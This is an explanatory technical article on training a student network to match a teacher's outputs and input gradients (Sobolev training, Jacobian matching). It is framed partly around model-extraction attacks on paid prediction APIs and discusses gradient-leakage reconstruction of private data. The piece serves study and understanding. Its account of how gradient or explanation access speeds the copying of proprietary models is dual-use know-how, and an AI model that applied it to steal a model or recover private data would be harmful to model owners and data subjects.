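# Matching a network's gradients as well as its outputs: Sobolev training, Jacobian matching and model theft

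## What does it mean to copy a network through its gradients?

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns another list, such as a score for each kind of object the photograph might show. It computes the output through layers of simple arithmetic, whose constants, called weights, are set during training. A second network can learn to reproduce this function from examples of its behaviour, without access to the weights. Engineers use this method to make small, fast copies of large, slow networks, and attackers use it to copy networks that their owners keep on a server and charge for by the query.

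The copier usually works from outputs alone. They send inputs to the first network, record its outputs, and train a second network to return the same ones. But the software that trains networks can also compute how much each output would change if any one input value changed slightly. These rates of change are the network's input gradients, and a copier who has them can train the second network to match the slopes of the first network's function as well as its values.

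A network small enough to work by hand makes the terms concrete. It has two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs:

$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2),\quad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),\quad z_1=2h_1+h_2,\quad z_2=h_1-h_2.$$

The function $\max(0,\cdot)$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a standard part of neural networks. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. At the input $(2,1)$, the hidden units take the values 3 and 1, and the outputs are 7 and 2.

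### Teacher, student and distillation

Suppose the two outputs are scores for "cat" and "dog". Raw scores of this sort are logits. To turn them into probabilities, a classifier applies the softmax function,

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $T$, the temperature, is normally 1. Logits of 7 and 2 then give probabilities of 0.993 and 0.007. At a temperature of 5 the same logits give 0.73 and 0.27, which is the same ranking with much less contrast.

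Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the standard recipe for copying from such outputs, and the name distillation. The original network is the teacher and the copy is the student. The student trains on the teacher's probabilities, the soft targets, because these carry more than the name of the winning class. A picture of a BMW has only a tiny chance of passing for a garbage truck, in their example, but that chance is still many times larger than its chance of passing for a carrot. Ratios like this show how the teacher generalises, and a bare label omits them. Raising the temperature makes them large enough to affect training. With $p$ for the teacher's probabilities, $q$ for the student's and $y$ for the correct label, the usual loss is

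$$L=T^2\,H\big(p^{(T)},q^{(T)}\big)+\lambda\,H\big(y,q^{(1)}\big),\qquad H(p,q)=-\sum_i p_i\log q_i .$$

The superscripts give the temperature, and $\lambda$ is a small weight on the true labels, if the copier has any. The factor $T^2$ is there because the training signal from soft targets shrinks as $1/T^2$. At very high temperatures, if each set of logits has a mean of zero, minimising the soft part amounts to minimising the squared difference between the student's logits and the teacher's.

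A student network can learn a lot from a teacher's outputs alone. On handwritten digits, a large teacher made 67 test errors and a smaller network trained on labels made 146. When Hinton and colleagues also trained the smaller network to match the teacher's soft targets, it made 74. In another run, they removed every image of a 3 from the student's training data. After they corrected a single constant, the student still recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like only from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" on pictures of other digits.

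Hinton and colleagues also argued that what a network has learned should be thought of as its mapping from inputs to outputs, not as its particular weights. On that view, a full copy of the network would match the slopes of this mapping as well as its values.

### The Jacobian, in numbers

The input gradient of an output is the vector of its derivatives with respect to every input. At $(2,1)$ both hidden units of the toy network are positive, so $z_1=2(x_1+x_2)+(x_1-x_2)=3x_1+x_2$ and its input gradient is $(3,1)$. In the same way $z_2=2x_2$, with input gradient $(0,2)$. Stacking the gradients, one row per output, gives the Jacobian matrix:

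$$J=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying $J$ by a small step in the input predicts the change in the output. For a step of $(0.1,\,0.2)$, the predicted changes are $0.3+0.2=0.5$ and $0.4$, so the predicted outputs are 7.5 and 2.4. Running the network at $(2.1,\,1.2)$ gives exactly those values.

For the longer step $(0,2)$, the Jacobian predicts outputs of 9 and 6, but the network returns 10 and 5 at $(2,3)$. The second hidden unit falls to zero where $x_2$ overtakes $x_1$ and stays at zero beyond that line, where a different Jacobian applies. All ReLU networks divide the input space into regions in this way. Srinivas and Fleuret (2018) point out in *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching* that the first-order prediction is exact inside a region but not guaranteed to hold outside it. A network with smooth units has no sharp borders, and the error grows roughly with the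 square of the step size.

The gradient also depends on which output one differentiates. The probability of "cat" at $(2,1)$ has a tiny input gradient, $(0.020,\,-0.007)$, because the softmax is already close to certainty and hardly changes, even though the logits are as steep as before.

The Jacobian is also convenient for copying because its size depends only on the number of inputs and outputs, so a copier can compare the Jacobians of two networks with quite different architectures. In *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks*, Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues (2017) built a training method on this comparison, with a loss that penalises differences in derivatives as well as in values. They also noted that when the function to be learned is itself a network, its derivatives can be computed, but people generally don't use them.

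### What a gradient costs to compute

Software computes these derivatives by running the network forward, storing the intermediate values, and then working backwards from the outputs by the chain rule, instead of nudging each input in turn. The backward pass starts with a weight for each output. In the toy network, the weights $(1,-1)$ give the slope of the cat score minus the dog score. The first hidden unit feeds the outputs with coefficients 2 and 1, so it receives $2-1=1$. The second has coefficients 1 and $-1$, so it receives $1+1=2$. Passing these values back to the inputs gives $1+2=3$ for $x_1$ and $1-2=-1$ for $x_2$. The result, $(3,-1)$, is the first row of the Jacobian minus the second, computed without constructing the full matrix. A weighted sum of rows like this is called a vector–Jacobian product, and each backward pass computes one, however many inputs there are.

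Estimates of the computation needed for a gradient differ somewhat. The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) says the gradient of a single output takes two to three times as much computation as evaluating the function, and is guaranteed to take no more than six times as much. The textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives four to five times as the common figure. For networks that consist mostly of matrix multiplications, one can count the operations. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online book *How To Scale Your Model*, does this for the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The backward pass of training takes twice as much computation as the forward pass. Half of it goes to derivatives with respect to the weights and half to derivatives with respect to each layer's inputs. An input gradient needs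 only the second half, so answering a query with both an output and a gradient takes about as much computation as two forward passes, instead of one for the output alone, plus the memory for the stored values.

Computing the full Jacobian takes one backward pass per output, so a classifier with 1,000 classes needs 1,000 passes for each input. People copying a network therefore tend to use only one row or a random mixture of rows.

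### Input gradients and parameter gradients

Training a network uses the other half of the backward pass, the derivatives of a loss with respect to the weights, called parameter gradients. In the toy network, the derivative of $z_1$ with respect to the weight that joins it to $h_1$ is 3, the value of $h_1$. A parameter gradient describes how the output responds when the weights change and the input stays fixed, whereas an input gradient holds the weights fixed and varies the input. A parameter gradient has one entry per weight, so two networks of different design have parameter gradients of different lengths, which rules out comparing them entry by entry.

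The distinction needs care because "gradient matching" also commonly refers to work on parameter gradients. In federated learning, for example, several parties, such as hospitals, train a shared network by exchanging parameter gradients instead of their data. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) showed that these gradients can reveal the data. The attacker starts with a random input and label, computes the parameter gradient they would produce, and adjusts them until that gradient matches the one a victim shared. The adjusted input then closely resembles the victim's private image or sentence. *Images in Motion?* (2025) extends such reconstruction to video. Unlike in model theft, the attacker here already has the network and wants the data.

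A second line of work uses gradient matching to shrink training sets. In *Dataset Condensation with Gradient Matching*, Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020) construct a small synthetic dataset that produces parameter gradients similar to those from the real one. *Delving into Effective Gradient Matching for Dataset Condensation* (2022) explains that if the gradients agree, training follows the same path on either set.

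Copying a function calls for input gradients, and from here on "gradient" without a qualifier means those.

### When is a copy good?

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish the goals an attacker may have. The easiest is task accuracy, where the student $S$ should predict the true label $y$ of an input $x$ as often as possible, maximizing $\Pr[\arg\max S(x)=y]$. For fidelity, the student should instead predict the same label as the teacher $F$ as often as possible, maximizing $\Pr[\arg\max S(x)=\arg\max F(x)]$. Functional equivalence is the strictest and requires $S(x)=F(x)$ for every possible input.

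A student that corrects the teacher's mistakes gains accuracy but loses fidelity. Accuracy is enough for a thief who wants a working product, but someone who wants to prepare an attack on the original by searching the copy for inputs that fool it needs the copy to reproduce the teacher's mistakes as well.

Recovering the exact weights is not on the list, because outputs cannot determine them. In the toy network, doubling the weights into $h_1$ and halving the weights out of it leaves every output and every input gradient unchanged, so gradient access does not remove this ambiguity.

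Even functional equivalence can be infeasible. Jagielski and colleagues describe small networks that return zero everywhere except on a minute part of the input space, and finding that part can take a number of queries exponential in the network's width. Gradients don't help, because they are also zero wherever the output is flat. Trained networks are seldom as hard to copy as these worst cases, but students still fail to match them exactly. The same researchers repeatedly trained students on one teacher's labels for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, varying only the sources of randomness. Fidelity on test images was 93.4 per cent, and fixing every random seed to the teacher's own raised it to only 93.7 per cent. On random noise images, fidelity was between 59 and 66 per cent. Many different functions fit the same finite set of answers, and the intuitive case for matching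 gradients is that the slopes at those points would rule some of them out.

### Levels of access

How good a copy can be also depends on what the owner's server sends back. Jagielski and colleagues order the possible answers from the bare label, through the label with its score and the scores of the top few classes, up to all probabilities and finally all logits. Gradients, hidden states (the values of the inner units, 3 and 1 in the toy network at $(2,1)$) and the weights themselves extend the range. Their largest teacher, an image classifier with 193 million weights, gives a sense of the quantities:

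| Access | What the attacker receives | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Text or label | the answer alone | one name out of 1,000 |
| Probabilities or logits | a score for every class | 1,000 numbers per query |
| Gradient | the slope of one output in every input direction | 150,528 numbers per query |
| Hidden states | the values of the inner units | varies with the layer |
| Weights | the network itself | 193 million numbers, once |

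An attacker who has the weights can compute everything else in the table without further queries. Some explanation APIs, which report how much each input feature mattered to a prediction, return gradients or something close to them, though few owners would knowingly offer gradients to strangers. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) classes gradient-based attacks separately from those that rely on queries for outputs.

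A gradient from this classifier holds about 150 times as many numbers as its full list of probabilities, but that count is a poor guide to how much the gradient reveals about the model. For a linear model, $f(x)=\langle w,x\rangle$, the gradient at any input is the weight vector $w$. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) observe in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* that one query therefore reveals the whole model. A second gradient would add nothing. Within a region of the toy network, every input likewise returns the same Jacobian. Extra outputs can be just as redundant. When Jagielski and colleagues copied their large classifier, students that saw only the five highest probabilities did about as well as students that saw all 1,000.

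The useful comparison holds the number of queries fixed. One attacker sends a thousand inputs and receives only the outputs, while another sends a thousand inputs and receives the gradients as well. The comparison measures how much better the second attacker's copy is, in accuracy or in fidelity.

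## How is a student trained on a teacher's gradients?

To train a student on gradients as well as outputs, the copier adds a penalty for differences in slope to the distillation loss. Write $F$ for the teacher, $S$ for the student, $J_F$ and $J_S$ for their Jacobians, and $x_1,\dots,x_N$ for the training inputs. With squared errors throughout, the loss is

$$L=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Big(\|S(x_i)-F(x_i)\|^2+\alpha\,\|J_S(x_i)-J_F(x_i)\|^2\Big),$$

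where the second norm sums the squares of all the matrix entries, and $\alpha$ sets how much slopes count relative to outputs. This is the first-order case of the Sobolev loss that Czarnecki and colleagues proposed. The name comes from Sobolev spaces, in which the distance between two functions depends on their derivatives as well as their values. The general loss adds terms for second and higher derivatives. For ReLU networks that output raw scores those terms would be useless, because inside each linear region all the higher derivatives are zero. Fisher, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models*, mention an older name for the method, Hermite learning, after the classical technique of fitting a curve to given values and slopes.

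### One training step

The toy network from the previous section can serve as the teacher, with only its cat score to copy. The student has a single hidden unit,

$$S(x)=a\,\max(0,\;w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b),$$

and starts with $a=2$, $w_1=w_2=1$ and $b=0$. One step of training at the input $(2,1)$, with $\alpha=1$, goes as follows.

1. The teacher runs forward and returns 7, then backward and returns the input gradient $(3,1)$. The teacher never changes, so the copier can compute both once and store them.
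2. The student runs forward. Its hidden unit takes the value 3 and its output is 6.
3. The student runs backward to its inputs, which gives the input gradient $(aw_1,\,aw_2)=(2,2)$.
4. The copier compares the two networks. The student's output is too low by 1 and its gradient is off by $(-1,1)$, so the loss is $1+2=3$.
5. The software differentiates this loss with respect to the student's weights and changes each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

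The last step differs from ordinary training. The output term depends on the weights through the forward pass, and standard backpropagation handles it. The gradient term, $(aw_1-3)^2+(aw_2-1)^2$, depends on the weights through the backward pass of step 3, so the software has to differentiate that backward pass too. The two terms contribute these parameter gradients:

| Weight | Output term | Gradient term | Sum |
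|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | −6 | 0 | −6 |
| $w_1$ | −8 | −4 | −12 |
| $w_2$ | −4 | +4 | 0 |
| $b$ | −4 | 0 | −4 |

A negative entry means the weight should grow. The output term alone would increase both input weights to raise the output from 6 towards 7, even though the student is already too steep in the $x_2$ direction. The gradient term cancels the increase in $w_2$ and strengthens the one in $w_1$. A step of size 0.01 reduces the loss from 3 to 1.66.

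Differentiating through a backward pass is called double backpropagation. Drucker and LeCun introduced it in the early 1990s to penalise large input gradients. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) explains it by treating the forward and backward passes as one network of twice the depth, whose final output is the input gradient. Ordinary backpropagation through this network gives the parameter gradients.

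Etmann also counted the operations needed to train on each input, where one operation is a pass of data through one layer in either direction. The count excludes the products that form the parameter gradients. Ordinary training of a network with $L$ layers needs $2L-1$ operations, and training with an added gradient term generally needs $5L-2$. For ten layers, these totals are 19 and 48. With ReLU units and logits as the matched outputs, one of the passes drops out and the total is $4L-1$, or 39 for ten layers. Matching one gradient therefore requires roughly two to two and a half times as much computation per training step.

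One can also avoid the second differentiation. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) penalises large gradients by first computing the gradient's direction and then treating it as fixed. The method approximates the slope from the change in the loss over a short step in that direction, so training needs only ordinary backpropagation. On large networks this was considerably faster than double backpropagation. A copier could use the same method by comparing how much the teacher's and the student's outputs change over the step.

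### Random projections

The toy student had one output to match. A 100-class classifier for 32×32 colour images has $32\times32\times3=3{,}072$ inputs, so its Jacobian has 307,200 entries for every image. Computing the Jacobian takes 100 backward passes, and the software must differentiate all of the student's passes. A ten-layer student would need 2,919 layer operations per image instead of 19, according to Etmann's formula, $2L-1+C(3L-1)$ for $L$ layers and $C$ outputs. Etmann found a way to share work between the passes of ReLU networks, which reduces the total to 2,019.

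Czarnecki and colleagues avoid most of this computation by matching a random weighted sum of the Jacobian's rows. At each step the copier draws a random vector $v$ of length 1, with one entry per output, and penalises the difference between $v^\top J_S$ and $v^\top J_F$. Each is a single vector–Jacobian product, with 3,072 entries in the example.

A single projection leaves most of the Jacobian undetermined, since many matrices share the same mixture of rows. Averaged over all directions of $v$, however, the penalty is proportional to the full one. With $k$ outputs,

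$$\mathbb{E}_v\,\|v^\top J_S-v^\top J_F\|^2=\frac1k\,\|J_S-J_F\|^2 .$$

A student that keeps this average at zero has matched every row. Training is noisy, though, because each step corrects the student only along the mixture drawn for that step. Each new $v$ also requires another backward pass through the teacher, which for an attacker means another gradient query, so the copier can no longer store one result per input and reuse it.

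Czarnecki and colleagues used this version to copy agents that play Atari games, networks that take a frame of the game and return a probability for each action. The loss combined the usual divergence between the teacher's and student's probabilities with the mismatch between the projected gradients of their log probabilities.

One can also project on the input side. Fisher and colleagues study training on a function's slopes along a few chosen input directions, which is common practice in scientific computing. Each direction gives one number per output, whereas a mixture of rows gives one per input.

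Random projections are also useful for checking a finished student. *Inverse Design for Conditional Distribution Matching* (2026) compares the image generator SDXL-Base with SDXL-Lightning, a faster model distilled from it, using ten projections for each of 100 prompts. The Jacobians differed far more on 16 of the prompts than on the rest, and the size of the gap between the two models' outputs did not predict which prompts these were. Ordinary distillation can therefore produce a student whose outputs are similar to the teacher's but whose Jacobians are quite different.

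### Gradient matching as training on noisy inputs

A student without access to the teacher's gradients can still learn something about them by adding small random noise to each input and matching the teacher's outputs on the noisy inputs. Srinivas and Fleuret argue that this amounts to matching Jacobians, and they use the connection to choose a loss for Jacobian matching.

To derive the result for one output, let $g=F-S$ be the gap between the networks at $x$, and let $\xi$ be Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ in every input coordinate. To second order,

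$$g(x+\xi)\approx g+\nabla g^\top\xi+\tfrac12\,\xi^\top H\,\xi,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the gap. Now square this and average over the noise. Products with an odd number of noise factors average to zero. The coordinates of $\xi$ are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, so $(\nabla g^\top\xi)^2$ averages to $\sigma^2\|\nabla g\|^2$, and $\xi^\top H\xi$ averages to $\sigma^2$ times the trace of $H$, the sum of its diagonal entries. The result is

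$$\mathbb{E}\big[g(x+\xi)^2\big]=g^2+\sigma^2\|\nabla g\|^2+\sigma^2\,g\,\operatorname{tr}H+O(\sigma^4).$$

The first two terms are the Sobolev loss with $\alpha=\sigma^2$. Srinivas and Fleuret's proposition contains only these two and gives the remaining error as $O(\sigma^4)$. Their proof omits the third term because it expands the networks only to first order, but that term is of the same order in $\sigma$ as the gradient term they keep.

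The missing term can be large. For a teacher $F(x)=x^2$ and a student that always returns zero, the exact average of the squared gap at $x=1$ is $1+6\sigma^2+3\sigma^4$, whereas the proposition gives $1+4\sigma^2$. The missing $2\sigma^2$ term is $\sigma^2$ times the gap, 1, times the gap's second derivative, 2.

The term vanishes when the student's outputs match the teacher's, so the two methods are nearly the same near the end of successful training. For smooth networks, they are different objectives early in training. The term also vanishes for piecewise-linear networks, whose second derivatives are zero inside each linear region, and Srinivas and Fleuret say that their error is then exactly zero. That holds only while the noise stays within one linear region of both networks. In the toy teacher, the nearest border is about 0.71 from $(2,1)$. Noise with $\sigma=0.1$ practically never crosses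 it, but with $\sigma=0.5$ about 8 per cent of the noisy inputs do.

Srinivas and Fleuret's distillation experiments also fell outside the small-noise regime. They gave the output and Jacobian terms equal weight, which corresponds to $\sigma=1$ in the formula. In a separate test in the same paper, noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 was enough to cut a classifier's accuracy from 65 to 18 per cent. The equivalence is therefore a reason to choose squared error on the Jacobians, but it describes the actual training poorly.

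If the outputs are probabilities and the loss is cross-entropy, the same first-order argument gives a different gradient term,

$$-\sigma^2\sum_i\frac{\nabla F_i^\top\nabla S_i}{S_i}.$$

Dividing by the student's probability $S_i$ makes this unstable. If the student gives a class a probability of 0.001, that class's term is multiplied by 1,000. The expression also has no minimum, because it keeps falling as the student's gradient grows in the teacher's direction. A second-order expansion adds terms including $\tfrac12\sigma^2\sum_i F_i\|\nabla S_i\|^2/S_i^2$, which penalises large gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret found that squared error worked much better in practice and was easier to tune.

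### Cheaper substitutes

Srinivas and Fleuret match a single row of the Jacobian, the gradient of the correct class's score, instead of a random mixture of rows. When there are no labels, they suggest using the teacher's highest-scoring class, which is usually the correct one. Matching one row gives the student no information about the slopes of the other 99 scores, but it needs no random draws, and the copier can store the teacher's gradient.

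They also used a loss that compares only the directions of two gradients, by dividing each by its length:

$$\left\|\frac{\nabla F}{\|\nabla F\|}-\frac{\nabla S}{\|\nabla S\|}\right\|^2 .$$

For the toy pair, with gradients $(3,1)$ and $(2,2)$, this loss is 0.21. A student with gradient $(6,2)$ would score zero, even though its gradient is twice as large as the teacher's. Srinivas and Fleuret needed this loss to match inner layers of a teacher and a student with different designs, where there is no reason to expect the two gradients to have the same scale.

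Jafari, Rezagholizadeh and Ghodsi (2023), in *Improved knowledge distillation by utilizing backward pass knowledge in neural networks*, replace the Jacobian with the gradient of a single number, the squared gap $\|S(x)-F(x)\|^2$. They use this gradient to find new training inputs where the student's error is larger, rather than training the student to match it. They move an existing input in the direction in which the gap grows fastest, then train the student on the teacher's output there. In the toy example this direction is $(2,-2)$, and moving from $(2,1)$ to $(2.2,\,0.8)$ widens the gap from 1 to 1.4. They alternate between generating inputs and training on them, and finish with a round on the original data alone.

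One backward pass computes a random projection of the Jacobian directly, so Jafari and colleagues are mistaken when they justify their method partly by saying that such projections still require the full Jacobian. Their proxy also misses differences in slope at inputs where the student's output happens to match the teacher's exactly. The squared gap between the outputs has zero gradient there, however much the slopes differ, so the input does not move.

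Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles*, also train the student on perturbed inputs, but use the teacher's gradient to choose the perturbation. They weight the teacher's outputs randomly, compute the gradient of the weighted sum with respect to the input, and move the input a small step along that gradient. They then train the student to match the teacher's outputs at the new input, which requires no double backpropagation.

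They argue against Gaussian noise because realistic images occupy a low-dimensional part of the input space, and most random directions lead out of it. Simple geometry also supports their case. In 3,072 dimensions, a random step typically has a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{3072}\approx0.018$ with any given direction, so it changes an output by roughly 2 per cent as much as an equally long step along the gradient.

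Nam and colleagues found that training students on gradient-guided perturbations brought their Jacobians clearly closer to the teacher's than ordinary distillation did, while Gaussian noise gave no significant improvement. The teacher was an ensemble, and the perturbations still helped when the researchers computed them on a separate network trained in the same way but outside the ensemble, so useful perturbations don't always need the teacher's own gradients. Nam and colleagues describe the method as a heuristic without theoretical guarantees.

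### Why the gradient loss can be hard to reduce

Even with exact gradients from the teacher, training may fail to match the student's gradients to them. Srinivas and Fleuret found this when they replaced a four-layer student with a nine-layer one, which was learning from a 34-layer image classifier. The optimiser could not reduce the Jacobian loss. They then tried matching the gradients of inner layers. During training, the Jacobian loss fell by 26 per cent at the student's second layer, 16 per cent at the fourth, 12 per cent at the sixth and 1 per cent at the eighth. They conjecture that the training signal fades as it passes through the doubled network, as it can in very deep networks, but they did not test this explanation.

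Memory is also a constraint, because the software has to keep the intermediate values of both passes. Srinivas and Fleuret trained on 8 images at a time in these experiments, compared with 128 in their smaller ones.

ReLU units cause a separate difficulty. A ReLU's slope is 0 below its threshold and 1 above it, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. This is why the gradient term in the table above contributed nothing to $b$, the constant that sets where the hidden unit switches on. Etmann shows that in any ReLU network with linear outputs, a loss on input gradients has zero derivative with respect to every such constant.

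For example, suppose the teacher is $\max(0,x)$ and the student is $\max(0,x+1)$, which has the right slope but switches on too early. At $x=-0.5$ the teacher's slope is 0 and the student's is 1. Lowering the student's constant from 1 to 0 would fix this, but the gradient term's derivative with respect to that constant is zero. The gradient term instead reduces the unit's weights, which also flattens the student at positive $x$, where its slope was correct. Only the output term moves the threshold in the right direction. Changing a unit's weights does shift its threshold, and if the network ends in a softmax, the gradient term also has some effect on the constants because the softmax is curved.

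The loss also jumps whenever a threshold crosses a training input, because the network's slope at that input changes abruptly. Etmann considers this a minor problem in practice. Averaging over a batch of inputs smooths the jumps, as he showed on a small network fitted to a sine curve.

*Sobolev Training for Implicit Neural Representations with Approximated Image Derivatives* (Yuan, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) measured how much the choice of unit matters. Each network was trained on one pixel in 16 of a single image and learned to map pixel coordinates to colours. The target slopes were the differences between neighbouring pixels. With ReLU units the derivative loss levelled off well above zero, while with sine units, which are smooth, it came close to zero. Training on the slopes improved the reconstruction of the unseen pixels in both cases, from 26.6 to 28.6 decibels for ReLU and from 26.2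 to 30.3 for sine. ReLU networks can therefore benefit from gradient matching even if they fit the gradients badly.

### What theory guarantees

These difficulties concern training, not what ReLU networks can represent. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that for any function with continuous first derivatives on a closed and bounded region, and any tolerance, some ReLU network with one hidden layer matches both the function's values and its slopes to within that tolerance.

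The proof starts from a 1991 theorem by Hornik, which shows that a sum of sigmoids (smooth S-shaped units) can approximate both a function and its gradients. Each sigmoid can then be built from ReLUs by cutting its curve into short pieces and replacing each piece with a straight line between its ends. By the mean value theorem, each line has the same slope as the curve somewhere within the piece, and the curve's slope hardly varies along a short enough piece. The line is therefore close to the curve in both height and slope, and a sum of ReLUs can produce any such chain of lines.

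The same paper also shows that for any finite set of inputs, some ReLU network has exactly the prescribed values and slopes there, even if these are unrelated. The construction places a narrow bump with the right height and tilt at each input, and in one dimension the network is zero everywhere else. A student can therefore reach zero Sobolev loss on its training set and still be wrong at almost every new input. Values and slopes cannot be chosen independently over a whole region, because no function can come arbitrarily close to both the values of one function and the slopes of a different one.

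The approximation theorem allows a network of any size. Mahan, King and Cloninger (2020), in *Nonclosedness of Sets of Neural Networks in Sobolev Spaces*, show that networks of a fixed size with smooth units can approach certain functions, in values and derivatives, only if some weights grow without bound. For example, two units with activation $\rho$ can compute $(\rho(x+h)-\rho(x))/h$, which tends to the derivative of $\rho$ as $h$ shrinks, but the outgoing weights, of size $1/h$, grow without bound. In their experiments the error fell quickly and the weights grew slowly, so the effect need not be severe.

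None of this shows that training will find a suitable network. Cocola and Hand (2020), in *Global Convergence of Sobolev Training for Overparameterized Neural Networks*, proved that training does find one for very wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They assume random initial weights, train only the weights into the hidden layer, and idealise training as gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. With high probability, the Sobolev loss falls exponentially to zero for $n$ inputs of length 1, no two too close together, with $k$ slopes given at each input.

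If the network has no additive constants such as $b$, the inputs must also not include two that are nearly opposite, and the slopes must be in directions nearly perpendicular to the input. Doubling the input of such a network doubles its output, so the output already determines the slope along the input's direction.

The ReLU's zero second derivative is not a problem here because, with so many random units, each weight needs to move only slightly and almost no thresholds have to cross a training input. But the required width grows at least as $n^6k^4$. For 1,000 inputs, $n^6$ alone is $10^{18}$, far more units than any real network has, although Cocola and Hand expect that better proofs would lower the exponent. Their theorem also covers arbitrary target values and slopes, including nonsensical ones, so it guarantees a low training loss but not accuracy on new inputs.

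*Generalization Guarantees for Multi-Input Neural Operator Learning in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) studies error on new inputs for networks that take whole functions as inputs and learn from noisy values and derivatives. The usual proof assumes that a small change in the weights causes only a small change in what the network computes, so a limited number of representative networks can stand for all the others. This assumption fails for the slopes of a ReLU network, where a tiny change in a weight can switch a slope from 0 to 1. The paper instead uses the pseudo-dimension, which is the largest number of points at which the networks can produce every possible pattern of values above and below some set of thresholds. It stays finite despite the jumps.

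## How many output queries is one gradient worth?

For a network with $d$ inputs and one output, an output query returns one number, while a gradient query returns that number and $d$ slopes. If every number were equally useful for copying the network, one gradient query would be worth $d+1$ output queries, or 3,073 for a colour image with 3,072 pixel values.

A linear model with a constant term, $f(x)=\langle w,x\rangle+b$, reaches this rate exactly. One gradient query returns $w$, and the output then gives $b$. A copier that sees only outputs gets one equation per query, so it needs $d+1$ queries, one for each unknown. The rate can be lower for other models, and higher in some settings.

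### How many points identify a function

Czarnecki and colleagues define two measures of the data needed to identify a function within a known family $\mathcal F$. $K_{reg}$ is the smallest number $K$ such that the function's values at any $K$ distinct inputs are enough to identify it. $K_{sob}$ is the smallest such number when the slopes at those inputs are also known. Both measures assume exact data, and neither includes the work of finding the function from that data.

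$K_{sob}$ never exceeds $K_{reg}$. If two functions in the family agree in value and slope at some set of $K_{reg}$ inputs, then they agree in value there, so by the definition of $K_{reg}$ they are the same function. A copier who also has the slopes therefore never needs more than $K_{reg}$ inputs.

For polynomials of degree at most $n$ in one variable, $K_{reg}=n+1$, because there are $n+1$ coefficients and two different polynomials of this degree can meet at no more than $n$ points. Now suppose that two of them agree in both value and slope at $m$ points. Their difference has a double root at each point, which makes $2m$ roots in all. A nonzero polynomial of degree $n$ has at most $n$ roots, so the two must be identical once $2m\ge n+1$. Hence

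$$K_{sob}=\left\lceil\frac{n+1}{2}\right\rceil .$$

For example, values and derivatives at two points are enough to determine a cubic, while values alone would require four points. Suppose $p(0)=1$, $p'(0)=-2$, $p(1)=0$ and $p'(1)=1$. The first two conditions give $p(x)=1-2x+c_2x^2+c_3x^3$. The other two become $c_2+c_3=1$ and $2c_2+3c_3=3$, so $c_2=0$ and $c_3=1$.

Czarnecki and colleagues give $\lceil n/2\rceil$ instead, which is correct for odd $n$ but one too low for even $n$. For $n=2$ it gives a single point, but $x^2$ and the zero polynomial both have value 0 and slope 0 at $x=0$, so that point can't distinguish them.

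The second example is the family of bell curves (normal densities) with unknown mean and standard deviation. A value and a slope at one input determine both constants, so $K_{sob}=1$. Two values can fail to determine them, even though there are only two unknowns. For example, a curve with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 has practically the same heights at 0 and 3 as one with mean 2.847 and standard deviation 1.641. Three values always suffice, because the logarithm of a bell curve is a quadratic and two different quadratics meet at most twice.

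The case closest to neural networks is a piecewise-linear function whose regions the copier already knows. On each region the function is $\langle w,x\rangle+b$ with its own $w$ and $b$, so the copier needs either $d+1$ values or one value and one gradient per region. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest a factor of $d+1$ for ReLU networks on this basis, but add that it doesn't carry over directly. The linear pieces of a real network share weights, so they are not independent, and the borders between regions are unknown.

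The definitions also need a small change when there is more than one input variable. "Any $K$ distinct inputs" includes inputs that all lie on one line, and values along a line can't identify a linear function of two variables, however many there are. Someone copying a network chooses their own queries, so the useful measure is the number of well-placed inputs needed. The proof that slopes never increase the number also holds for this version.

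Even with well-placed inputs, a gradient query may be worth less than the count of numbers it returns. A quadratic function of two variables has six coefficients, and two gradient queries return six numbers, a value and two slopes each, but these don't determine the quadratic. If $\ell(x)$ is a nonzero linear function that is zero on the line through the two query points, then $\ell(x)^2$ has value zero and gradient zero at both points, so adding it to the quadratic changes none of the six numbers. The copier needs a third point off the line. In $d$ dimensions, determining a quadratic takes $(d+1)(d+2)/2$ output queries or $d+1$ gradient queries, so each gradient query is worth $(d+2)/2$ output queries, about half of the $d+1$ numbers it returns. The other numbers are redundant because second derivatives are symmetric, so the rate at which the $x_1$ slope changes with $x_2$ equals the rate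 at which the $x_2$ slope changes with $x_1$.

### Estimating a gradient from outputs

A copier can estimate a gradient without access to it by querying an input, then moving one coordinate at a time by a small step $h$ and querying again:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\approx\frac{f(x+h\,e_i)-f(x)}{h},$$

where $e_i$ is a step of length 1 along coordinate $i$. This is the method of finite differences. In the toy network of the first section, the cat score is 7 at $(2,1)$, 7.3 at $(2.1,1)$ and 7.1 at $(2,1.1)$. The estimated slopes are $0.3/0.1=3$ and $0.1/0.1=1$, which are exactly right because all three inputs lie in the same linear region.

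The method takes $d+1$ output queries. Jordan's *Fast Quantum Algorithm for Numerical Gradient Estimation* gives this as the minimum for an ordinary computer. A quantum computer would need only one query, but the service would have to accept a superposition of inputs.

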